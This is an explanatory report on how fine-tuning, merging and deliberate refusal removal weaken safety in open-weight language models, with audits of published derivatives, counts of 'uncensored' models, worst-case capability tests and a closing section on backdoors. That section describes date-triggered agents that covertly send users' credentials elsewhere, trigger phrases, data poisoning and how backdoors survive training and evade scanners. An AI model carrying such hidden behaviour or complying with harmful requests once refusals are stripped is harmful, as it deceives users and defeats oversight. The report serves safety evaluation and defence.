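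Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. On the instruction datasets, it brought Llama-3.1-8B to 54–84%, compared with 34–59% for LoRA. The damage doesn't take much training either. In the LoRA runs that ended with a rise of at least 10 points, the median rise was 9 points after 200 examples and 18 after 400, out of a final 22.

Other studies found that fine-tuning on task data can make models less safe. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. They trained four models on GSM8K and, separately, on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and the rate rose in all eight cases, by 6 to 23 percentage points. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports increases in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on GSM8K, on sentence sentiment and on code.

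Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict over GSM8K. Djuhera and colleagues trained on the whole dataset six times, whereas Cao and colleagues stopped after 1,600 examples. They also used different harmful requests and a different automatic grader, and sampled the model's output more randomly, which can itself weaken refusal. The original model's rate was 11.3% in their tests and 0.7% in the other study, which shows how much the test conditions matter. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on the same model, so the safest reading is that a short run on mathematics usually does little harm and a long one may do a lot.

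The form of the answers may matter more than their subject. Cao and colleagues' medical data consisted of exam questions. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, used conversations between patients and doctors, which were among the most damaging data for Llama and Qwen models. Earlier research that Fraser and colleagues cite found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. A tester therefore needs more information than a model card that labels the data only as "medical" or "mathematics".

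Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the harm comes from new content or from fine-tuning itself. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own. The model trained on these answers was much less harmful than the one trained on the originals, and one pass over the Dolly questions slightly improved safety. This suggests that the parent's results hold better when the training answers resemble what the parent would have written.

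Makers can also add safety examples to the training data, as Djuhera and colleagues did with safe answers to harmful questions. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, adding 100 such examples reduced the rate of harmful replies from 28.3% to 17.8%, and adding 2,500 reduced it to 12.5%. The method was less reliable for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on PubMedQA, which gave harmful replies 12.5% of the time without safety examples, 26.0% with 100 and 12.2% with 2,500.

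### Refusals can fail while the model still recognises harm

Cao and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. For each original chat model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores how harmful a request is from the model's internal activity. They then applied the probe unchanged to every fine-tune, both at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, which is part of the marker that opens the model's turn.

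At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tunes, including the one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the reply, the gap between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in fine-tunes whose compliance had risen by at least 10 percentage points, and to 87% in the rest.

One request was for the best tools for scraping email addresses. On the researchers' scale, 0 is the original Llama's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. After Llama was trained on Alpaca, the score at the end of this request rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90, but the score just before the reply fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model listed the tools.

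This is good evidence against simple forgetting, the first of the two causes Qi and colleagues proposed. It doesn't establish the cause of the failure, because a probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. The separation was also less complete on requests from other sources, where the weakened models kept a median of 84% of the original gap, measured at the end of the request.

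The result matters mainly for deciding where to look when checking a derivative. Someone who inspected the model's internals at the end of the request would find nothing wrong, even though the model helps with nearly everything.

### Identical recipes give different models

Fine-tuning runs with the same data and settings can produce different results, because a random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, three runs that differed only in their seed ended up a median of 5 points, and as much as 26 points, apart in harmful compliance.

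Fraser and colleagues studied this variation with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each on about 14,600 examples from Alpaca or Dolly for up to five passes, using five random seeds, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. After four passes over Dolly, Llama complied with 73% of the requests when trained with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in the replies, since repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores. These scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Harmful compliance rose after the first pass, and further training either kept it at that level or increased it.

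The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the Hugging Face addresses it gives belong to the pre-trained versions. If the researchers used those versions, the experiment can't show how much refusal a chat model loses. It still shows that one test of one training run is weak evidence for a claim about a training recipe. A published experiment with the same parent, data and settings as a derivative therefore gives users only a rough estimate for that derivative.

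Compliance rates also don't measure how harmful the replies are. After training on Dolly, Mistral's replies to requests for hate speech became more toxic on average. Llama complied with more of the requests, but the toxicity of its replies changed little, and some of the replies counted as compliance were essentially harmless.

Fine-tuning can change what a test measures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally reasons before it answers, but Cao and colleagues found that it almost stopped doing so after training on the instruction datasets. The graders were therefore comparing direct answers with answers that had followed a chain of reasoning, so the researchers left the model out of their main results.

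### An audit of published fine-tunes

All these researchers trained the models they tested. Han and Takahashi instead tested fine-tunes that other people had published, choosing them from the model cards they had searched. Their main comparison covers eight derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B.

The safety score is the share of harmful requests or attacks that fail, averaged over five benchmarks. The acceptance score is the share of harmless requests that the model answers, averaged over three benchmarks. The table gives each model's change in both scores from the official chat version, in percentage points. The last column compares the refusal direction before and after fine-tuning. This direction is the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A value of 1 means the direction is the same, and 0 means it is unrelated.

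| Derivative | Safety | Acceptance | Safety note on card | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| Meta's pre-trained version | −17.5 | +3.5 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (conversation) | −14.2 | −0.8 | Yes | 0.18 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software functions) | −5.7 | −1.7 | No | 0.88 |
| code-instruct (programming) | −3.1 | +12.6 | No | 0.41 |
| CyberXP_Agent (assessing cyber threats) | −2.0 | +10.3 | Yes | 0.86 |
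| Abliterated (refusal removal) | −1.9 | −2.0 | Yes | 1.00 |
| APIGen-FC (calling software functions) | −1.1 | −0.9 | Yes | 0.98 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (step-by-step reasoning) | +6.2 | −0.5 | No | 0.98 |
| **From Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (programming) | −13.5 | −9.0 | No | 0.97 |
| hh_harmful (harmful replies) | −2.7 | −18.6 | No | 0.98 |
| DynaGuard (screening text) | +0.5 | −23.0 | Yes | 0.92 |
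| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (calling software functions) | +18.5 | −29.7 | Yes | 0.71 |

The Llama derivatives lost 4.9 points of safety on average, while the Qwen derivatives gained 0.7. The Llama average includes Meta's pre-trained version, which never had chat training, so its low score doesn't show what fine-tuning does. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Even if the remaining seven were a random sample, the 95% range for that average would run from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 9. But Han and Takahashi chose the models by hand, so the spread between individual models is more informative than the averages.

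Two more of the Llama models may not belong in the average. Han and Takahashi measured how much one weight matrix in each derivative differed from the official chat model's. Most differed by 1% to 4%, but Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct both differed by 18.3%, exactly as much as Meta's pre-trained version. The most likely explanation is that their makers started from the pre-trained version. If so, these two never had the chat model's refusals to lose. Without them, the average loss for the other five is only 0.9 points. Comparing their weights directly with the pre-trained version would show whether they started from it, and whether Aegis-SFT-DPO's loss of 14.2 points came from its training.

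Qwen3-1.7B-FC's gain of 18.5 points overstates its improvement, because the share of harmless requests it answered also fell by 29.7 points. The model seems to have become more reluctant to answer in general. DynaGuard is built to judge whether a text breaks a set of rules, and it answered some ordinary questions with verdicts, so neither of its scores reflects how a normal chat model behaves.

The safety notes on model cards were little help in telling which derivatives had lost points. Leaving out Meta's pre-trained version and Qwen3-1.7B-FC, five derivatives had a note and five did not, and each group lost an average of 3.7 points. Adding Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which has a note, brings the average loss for the models with notes close to zero.

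The change in a model's refusal direction was not a much better guide. Sushi-Coder's direction had hardly moved, with a similarity of 0.97, but the model lost 13.5 points. Han and Takahashi found only a weak correlation (−0.23) between this similarity and a model's overall decline, averaged over safety, misuse for cyberattacks, acceptance and general ability.

Most of these losses are much smaller than those Cao and colleagues found after instruction training. One reason may be that Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe, illegal or unethical requests. Using the same prompt throughout makes the comparison fair but may hide losses that users with another prompt, or none, would see. The official Llama model also scored only 55.8 out of 100 for safety, so its score had less room to fall than that of the larger Llama in the other experiment, which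 refused nearly everything.

The grading was noisy too. Three language models graded each reply by majority vote, and in a check of about 276,000 replies from repaired versions of the models, all three agreed on only 22.4%. Some replies were graded harmful even though they opened with a refusal. A change of 2 or 3 points in the table is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but losses of 13 or 14 points deserve a closer look.

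Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. Average safety rose by 1.4 points in the Llama group and fell by 2.3 in the Qwen group. Both groups include models that their makers had altered to refuse less, and the Llama group also includes a safety classifier, so these averages are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

### How a merge combines its parents

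In a merge by weighted average, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, a program calculates every weight separately. Suppose that two people fine-tune the same parent and a third person merges the results with α = 0.5. Three of the weights might look like this:

| Parent | Fine-tune A | Fine-tune B | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.010 | 0 |
| −0.030 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

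If models A and B are fine-tuned from the same parent, averaging their weights keeps half of any change that only one of them made and all of any change that both made equally. If A and B weakened refusal in the same way, averaging them won't restore it. If B is instead the unaltered parent, the merge halves every weight change from A's training.

Averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. If one model carries out 2% of harmful requests and the other 60%, an equal merge won't necessarily carry out 31%. As with rounding errors, a small change in the weights can turn a refusal into an agreement or have no effect, so a tester has to measure the merged model itself.

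### Merging can spread unsafe behaviour

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested merges of chat models with their own pre-trained versions, using Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B and varying the pre-trained share from 10% to 90%. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell as that share grew, then levelled off near the pre-trained models' scores, at about 43% to 60%. The models' knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed.

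The paper argues that such a merge poses no new risk, because anyone can already download the pre-trained version and the merge is at least as safe as that. This is a reasonable point about what a malicious user could gain, but it doesn't address the risk to someone who downloads the merge expecting the chat model's refusals. The claim that the merge is at least as safe is also an assumption, since merging weights doesn't guarantee that the result will behave somewhere between its parents.

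*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that neither parent had and may be easier to jailbreak. Hobbyists often merge several fine-tunes from different makers, but researchers have hardly tested such merges except to study deliberate attacks. Good safety results for each parent are therefore a weak basis for trusting the merged model.

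### Merging back can restore refusal

There is better evidence that merging can restore safety lost in fine-tuning. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models on reasoning, medical conversations, code and tool use. In every case, the fine-tuned model complied with more harmful requests than the original. They then averaged each fine-tune's weights with those of its original chat model, choosing the proportions by performance on the new task. This often brought compliance with harmful requests close to the original level, with little or no loss of the new skill.

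Djuhera and colleagues found a similar benefit but sometimes a larger downside. The table gives their results for two models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Their own method, the selective merge, uses a second copy of the model trained to give safe answers to harmful questions. It merges in that copy's adapter only at layers where the fine-tune has moved away from the direction of the original safety training.

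| Model and measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged with the original | Selective merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful replies | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics score | 73.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful replies | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics score | 54.6% | 77.0% | 65.7% | 78.4% |

Merging with the original model undid most of the damage for Llama, with almost no loss in performance. For Qwen, it undid about half of the damage and removed half of the improvement in mathematics.

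Both teams repaired fine-tunes they had made themselves. Han and Takahashi tried a related method, RESTA, on the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives in their audit. They made a harmful copy of the official chat model, subtracted its weights from the original's, and added half of the difference to each derivative. The average safety score rose from 50.9 to 56.7, slightly above the official model's 55.8, and the models' acceptance of harmless requests rose by 1.6 points. This kind of repair can therefore work even when the repairer doesn't know how a model was trained.

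These repairs work because the person merging deliberately chooses a second model with intact refusals, so the safety benefit doesn't extend to merges in general. If a model is labeled a "merge" and its card doesn't name the parent models and their proportions, readers have no reason to expect the same benefit.

### Derivatives of derivatives

A model fine-tuned from another fine-tune inherits its parent's refusal behavior. If training on instruction data has already weakened the parent's refusals, a second round of training on mathematics will probably leave them weak, and a comparison with the parent will show little further loss. Users usually need a comparison with the most recent ancestor that someone tested.

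The order of training can also affect safety. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-step experiment in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. This is a problem for derivatives, because their makers nearly always start from a model that has already had safety training.

Researchers know less about whether safety losses add up over several rounds of fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that they do, since even one round can weaken safety. The runs by Cao and colleagues suggest that the first few hundred examples cause most of the loss and later ones add less. But each run used a single dataset, and a second dataset of a different kind might cause another steep drop.

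After someone restores a fine-tune's refusals, the refusals may weaken again if another person trains the model on new data. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting and repairing such losses, leaves open whether repairs survive repeated fine-tuning. Test results from a repaired model therefore apply only until it is trained again.

### Judging a derivative by its data and recipe

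The evidence supports the following rough guide for a parent with good results in English. It assumes that the card describes the training truthfully.

| What the maker did | Use of the parent's safety results |
|---|---|
| Short LoRA training on a narrow task with answers in a fixed form, such as mathematics or exam questions | Treat them as a provisional estimate and confirm it with a short test |
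| Several passes over task data, or free-form answers in one field | Expect more harmful compliance, perhaps by 5 to 25 points, and test before relying on the model |
| Training on general or programming instructions, especially full fine-tuning | Do not rely on them |
| Merging a fine-tune back with its tested chat parent | Treat them as a rough guide and test the merge |
| Merging with a pre-trained or untested model | Do not rely on them |
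| Unknown data or unknown parents | Do not rely on them |

A result in the first two rows is somewhat more trustworthy if the parent model wrote the training answers itself or if the training data included a substantial number of safety examples. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggests a low-effort version of this, in which makers add a few dozen of the original model's own refusals to the training data, five copies of each, and then measure how much over-refusal they cause. It also recommends repeating the safety test in every language the model will serve, including those not in the training data.

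The Gemma 4 coding model described earlier belongs in the third row because its training data were programming solutions. In the closest available experiment, Cao and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on Code-Alpaca, and harmful compliance rose by only 2 to 10 points in at least two of the three runs, less than the row would lead readers to expect. But Ministral-8B's harmful compliance rose by up to 67 points on the same data. The Gemma 4 coding model has a newer parent model, different data and a different training recipe, so only a direct test can show which of the two results it resembles.

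## Models altered to remove refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, but some makers remove them on purpose and advertise the result, usually as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face's relation types, which record how one model was derived from another, don't include refusal removal, so researchers have to find these models through their names, model cards and parent models.

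### Searching by keyword and by relation

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the names, tags and cards of models on Hugging Face for 18 keywords, such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". Removing duplicates and models that don't generate text left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of September 2025, or about 0.4% of all models on the site. Some of these models may still refuse harmful requests, since a model made for role-play has not necessarily had its refusals removed.

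Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also used relations between models. A model card that doesn't mention refusals may still list a parent model whose refusals were removed, or a training dataset full of harmful replies. The researchers linked 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets in a graph of these relations. Starting from 1,218 models labelled uncensored and the same number labelled safe, they trained a neural network to classify the rest from each model's description and its neighbours in the graph. The network classified 11,598 models as uncensored.

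On the 2,436 labelled models, the network was right 98.9% of the time and keyword matching 74.2%. Keyword matching made about 630 errors, and its published precision implies that nearly all were of one kind. These must have been safe models wrongly flagged, because at most 352 uncensored models lacked the tag "uncensored", too few to account for the errors. Keyword matching must therefore have flagged about half of the safe models, perhaps because their developers used the same words in warnings.

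10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) also found many false hits. It collected 17,727 candidates, mostly through keyword searches, and an AI classifier rejected 30% of them.

Keyword searches miss models with invented names and uninformative model cards, but nobody knows how many. The graph can't be used to estimate the number, because 15,732 of its 17,104 models also came from keyword searches. A researcher could find more by listing every declared descendant of the known refusal-removed models, whatever its name.

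Lin and colleagues also count models that never had refusals to remove. Seven of the ten most downloaded models in their study are original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, including Mistral's pre-trained 7B model. These seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, so its download figures overstate the use of models altered to remove refusals.

### Numbers and downloads up to 2026

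NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, May 2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models as "abliterated", compared with about 600 in 2024. The other counts are based on different periods and definitions, so they don't form a trend.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models without effective refusals, including some official releases | 11,598 |
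| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Repositories that match a keyword | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original refusal-removed models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Same | Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |

10a Labs also found faster growth within its own data, with makers publishing about 89 original refusal-removed models a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, as the process became easier. An AI classifier produced these figures in a single pass and nobody checked them against human judgement, but consistent errors are unlikely to produce a fourfold rise.

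Downloads are modest for the number of models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, though data were missing for 837 models. One official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million at the time.

A few accounts serve most of these downloads. Of the 1,303 accounts, the top five had 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. The study's abstract gives the top 5% of providers just over 60%, which must be a mistake, because 5% would be about 65 accounts and the top 20 alone had far more than that share.

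The largest account belongs to a repackager and had 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of tracked downloads. 10a Labs lists it as the biggest publisher of compressed copies. This conflicts with the study's figure for all quantized models, which is only about 4.4 million downloads, or 10.1%. The true share for quantized models is probably much higher.

According to 10a Labs, three repackagers published 52% of the compressed copies, and only 24% of the makers of refusal-removed models also repackage models. Copies published by other people stay available if the original disappears. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to other platforms.

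### How the models behave

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones with 50 unsafe prompts, on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulation. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests without a jailbreak. GPT-5 graded the replies. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of cases.

The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%, counting partial compliance. One unaltered model, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distillation of Qwen, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some prompts tested Chinese content rules that unaltered models often ignored. On requests for harmful instructions, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75% after alteration.

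Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by taking one from each model family and favouring large and recent ones, so 80.0% is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. Lin and colleagues measured a somewhat lower rate in a different sample, where 84 uncensored models answered 69% of harmful prompts without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for 22 other models. Compressed copies answered 68%, and the models they were made from answered 72%. Compression therefore seems to preserve the removal of refusals about as well as most quantization preserves refusals in models that still have them.

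Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 replies from 27 models, about 90 for each. Two of the models had been altered to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The pilot also found that it is easy to get many ordinary models to comply with harmful requests. Across all the models, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research instead of admitting a harmful purpose. Someone willing to lie can therefore get part of what a model with its refusals removed offers, without downloading one. The pilot covered 26 of 152 planned types of misuse and allowed only one attempt per prompt, so persistent users may well get more.

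When a model has been altered to remove refusals, a high rate of compliance with harmful requests shows only that the alteration worked. A refusal test can still show that a model may be mislabeled. In Han and Takahashi's audit, for example, an "abliterated" Llama model scored almost as well on safety as the official version. But the difference between 80% and 95% compliance is a poor measure of danger, because a user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or switch to another model. The danger depends more on whether the answers would help someone do harm.

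### What people use them for

Makers and users cite several legitimate reasons for removing refusals. Specialists quoted in the NPR story say that security researchers need to discuss attacks that ordinary models may decline to explain, and that police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, argues in the same story that AI models are tools like search engines and that a few large companies should not decide what everyone may ask. Many people also want sexual or violent fiction. Lin and colleagues found that the makers of 3,446 models advertised them for sexual or other adult role-play, while 413 models were for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medical or anatomical questions.

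Published applications give some idea of how people use the models. 10a Labs identified 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a refusal-removed model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious because they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes.

Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229 such projects. The reviewers considered most of the projects benign and judged only 14 (6%) malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. The two studies define malice differently, and neither records what users did with the software. Most projects probably have few users, since those in the 10a Labs collection average about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

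Commercial services provide more direct evidence of harm. Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to open uncensored models. Ten of the applications offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse, some of which it later removed. The researchers also found 32 listings in three underground forums that referred to uncensored models, most of which advertised applications.

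Evidence of violent misuse is mostly anecdotal. The NPR story describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, but nobody appears to have verified the claim. The story also notes that people have planned mass violence using popular chatbots with safeguards in place. Criminals clearly want models with refusals removed and use some of them, but there is little evidence of how much additional harm these models have enabled.

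### Testing a flagship without its refusals

Before release, a developer can test a version of the model without refusals to estimate how much help it could give, since refusals in the released version may hide what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that they don't need to, because a skilled team can publish an altered copy for everyone else.

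Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared official Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with versions whose refusals they had removed. The models ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. For each version they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, which ordinary models rarely refuse, and compliance with openly dangerous requests. They then multiplied the two:

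effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after refusals are removed. In biology, most official Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

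This explains why the gap widens with model size. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both cases, the gap is 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the large one. The result also fits Sokhansanj's finding that larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones, since size affects how much a model knows and the alteration affects whether it complies.

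The trend is more informative than the absolute numbers. A model guessing at random would get a quarter of the four-choice questions right and still have a gap of about 0.23. The questions are also harmless stand-ins, and a model may be less accurate when someone asks for a complete dangerous procedure. On ordinary trivia questions, some altered versions' answers scored 10 to 30 points lower for quality than the originals' answers, while others were about as good.

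Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On a biology test that asks for long answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

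Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and the model stayed below o3. The model had not refused the cybersecurity tests even before it was altered.

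According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models, though they may have overestimated the increase because they did not give rival open models the same extra training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a less reassuring interpretation of the results, stressing that the best open and closed models came within five points of human experts on practical biological knowledge.

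Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with models that are already available. Each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk keeps rising. A worst-case test therefore needs a fixed threshold for danger as well as a comparison with existing models.

### Whether developers run worst-case tests

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's study the following month is still the clearest published example of such testing.

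Some developers now endorse such tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI in November 2026, calls worst-case capability tests a necessary step before an open release. It recommends full release only if the risk is also broadly acceptable for "uncensored" and maliciously fine-tuned versions. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before publishing the weights. That is a useful precaution, but it doesn't show whether anyone tested a version without refusals. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* also leaves this unclear for Google's model, stating only that Gemma goes through the same evaluations as Gemini.

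In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested the model with its safety training intact. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so the result may be close to what a copy altered to remove refusals could do in cybersecurity. The result does not show what such a copy would reveal about biology.

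Readers can assume that a model altered to remove refusals will comply with most harmful requests. A worst-case test of its flagship gives a reasonable estimate of its capabilities if the maker changed little besides the refusals. The estimate may be too low if the maker also trained the model on specialist material or merged it with a more capable one. Tools can also matter. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered gpt-oss model's improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser, which a user can connect to a model without changing any weights.

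## Checking for inherited flaws, hidden behaviour and malicious files

Makers of models with refusals removed usually advertise the change, but a derivative can also have dangers that its model card doesn't mention. It takes separate checks to find a weakness inherited from its parent, a hidden behaviour that someone planted in its weights, or harmful code in the download.

### Flaws inherited from the parent

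Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025) that weaknesses in a parent model often carry over to its fine-tunes, and do so more often than weaknesses found in unrelated models. A known flaw in a parent is therefore a reason to suspect every derivative until someone has checked it, and a popular flagship can have thousands. A parent's good test results are less useful for judging its derivatives, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

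Fixing the flagship model doesn't change existing derivatives, since each is a separate copy. Their makers would have to repeat the fine-tuning, merging or quantization on the corrected weights, and many hobbyists will have stopped maintaining their models by then.

Someone who finds a flaw in a model can use the family tree on Hugging Face to warn the makers of derivatives that name it as their parent, but not the makers of those that name no parent. Users can check whether a derivative was published before the fix. If it was, it must have the old weights, but a later one may have either the old or the fixed weights, so its card needs to name the exact parent version.

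### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a particular condition, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggests. A tester who doesn't know the phrase will see only normal behaviour.

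A trigger can also be a date. For *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models into software agents that behaved normally until the date in the system prompt reached 2026. From then on, the agents carried out the user's request but also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests and never mentioned it in their replies. On 18 benchmarks, the larger agents scored about the same on average as the original model. The smaller ones lost about 6 points, which a user could easily attribute to ordinary fine-tuning.

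An honest maker can also publish a model with a backdoor by training it on data that someone else has tampered with, and a large, mostly clean dataset is little protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

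### Whether backdoors survive further training

Ordinary backdoors often fade when someone trains the model on clean data. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three small models and then fine-tuned them on clean examples of the same task. The clean fine-tuning cut a simple backdoor's success rate from 87% to 4% in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 100% to 70% in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

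A backdoor designed to last did much better, working at least 99% of the time in all three models even after further training on mathematics and programming. However, that training included clean examples of the original task, which helped the backdoor survive. Without them, its success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%.

Other studies also found mixed results. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The model was 91.55% accurate on the new task, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. But Microsoft's *Detecting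 backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier research from Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

A fine-tune of a suspect model should therefore be treated as suspect too, even if the new training data is clean. Testing only the full-precision version can also miss an attack, because an attacker can prepare a model to misbehave only after it is quantized.

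### How well scanners find backdoors

Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It gives the model the opening markers of its chat format, which often makes the model reproduce some of those examples. The scanner then looks for recurring phrases in the output and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output unusually predictable and to hold the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.

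The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News (2026). With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner is less reliable for backdoors with varied output. Among six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, it found a working trigger in most but not all (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

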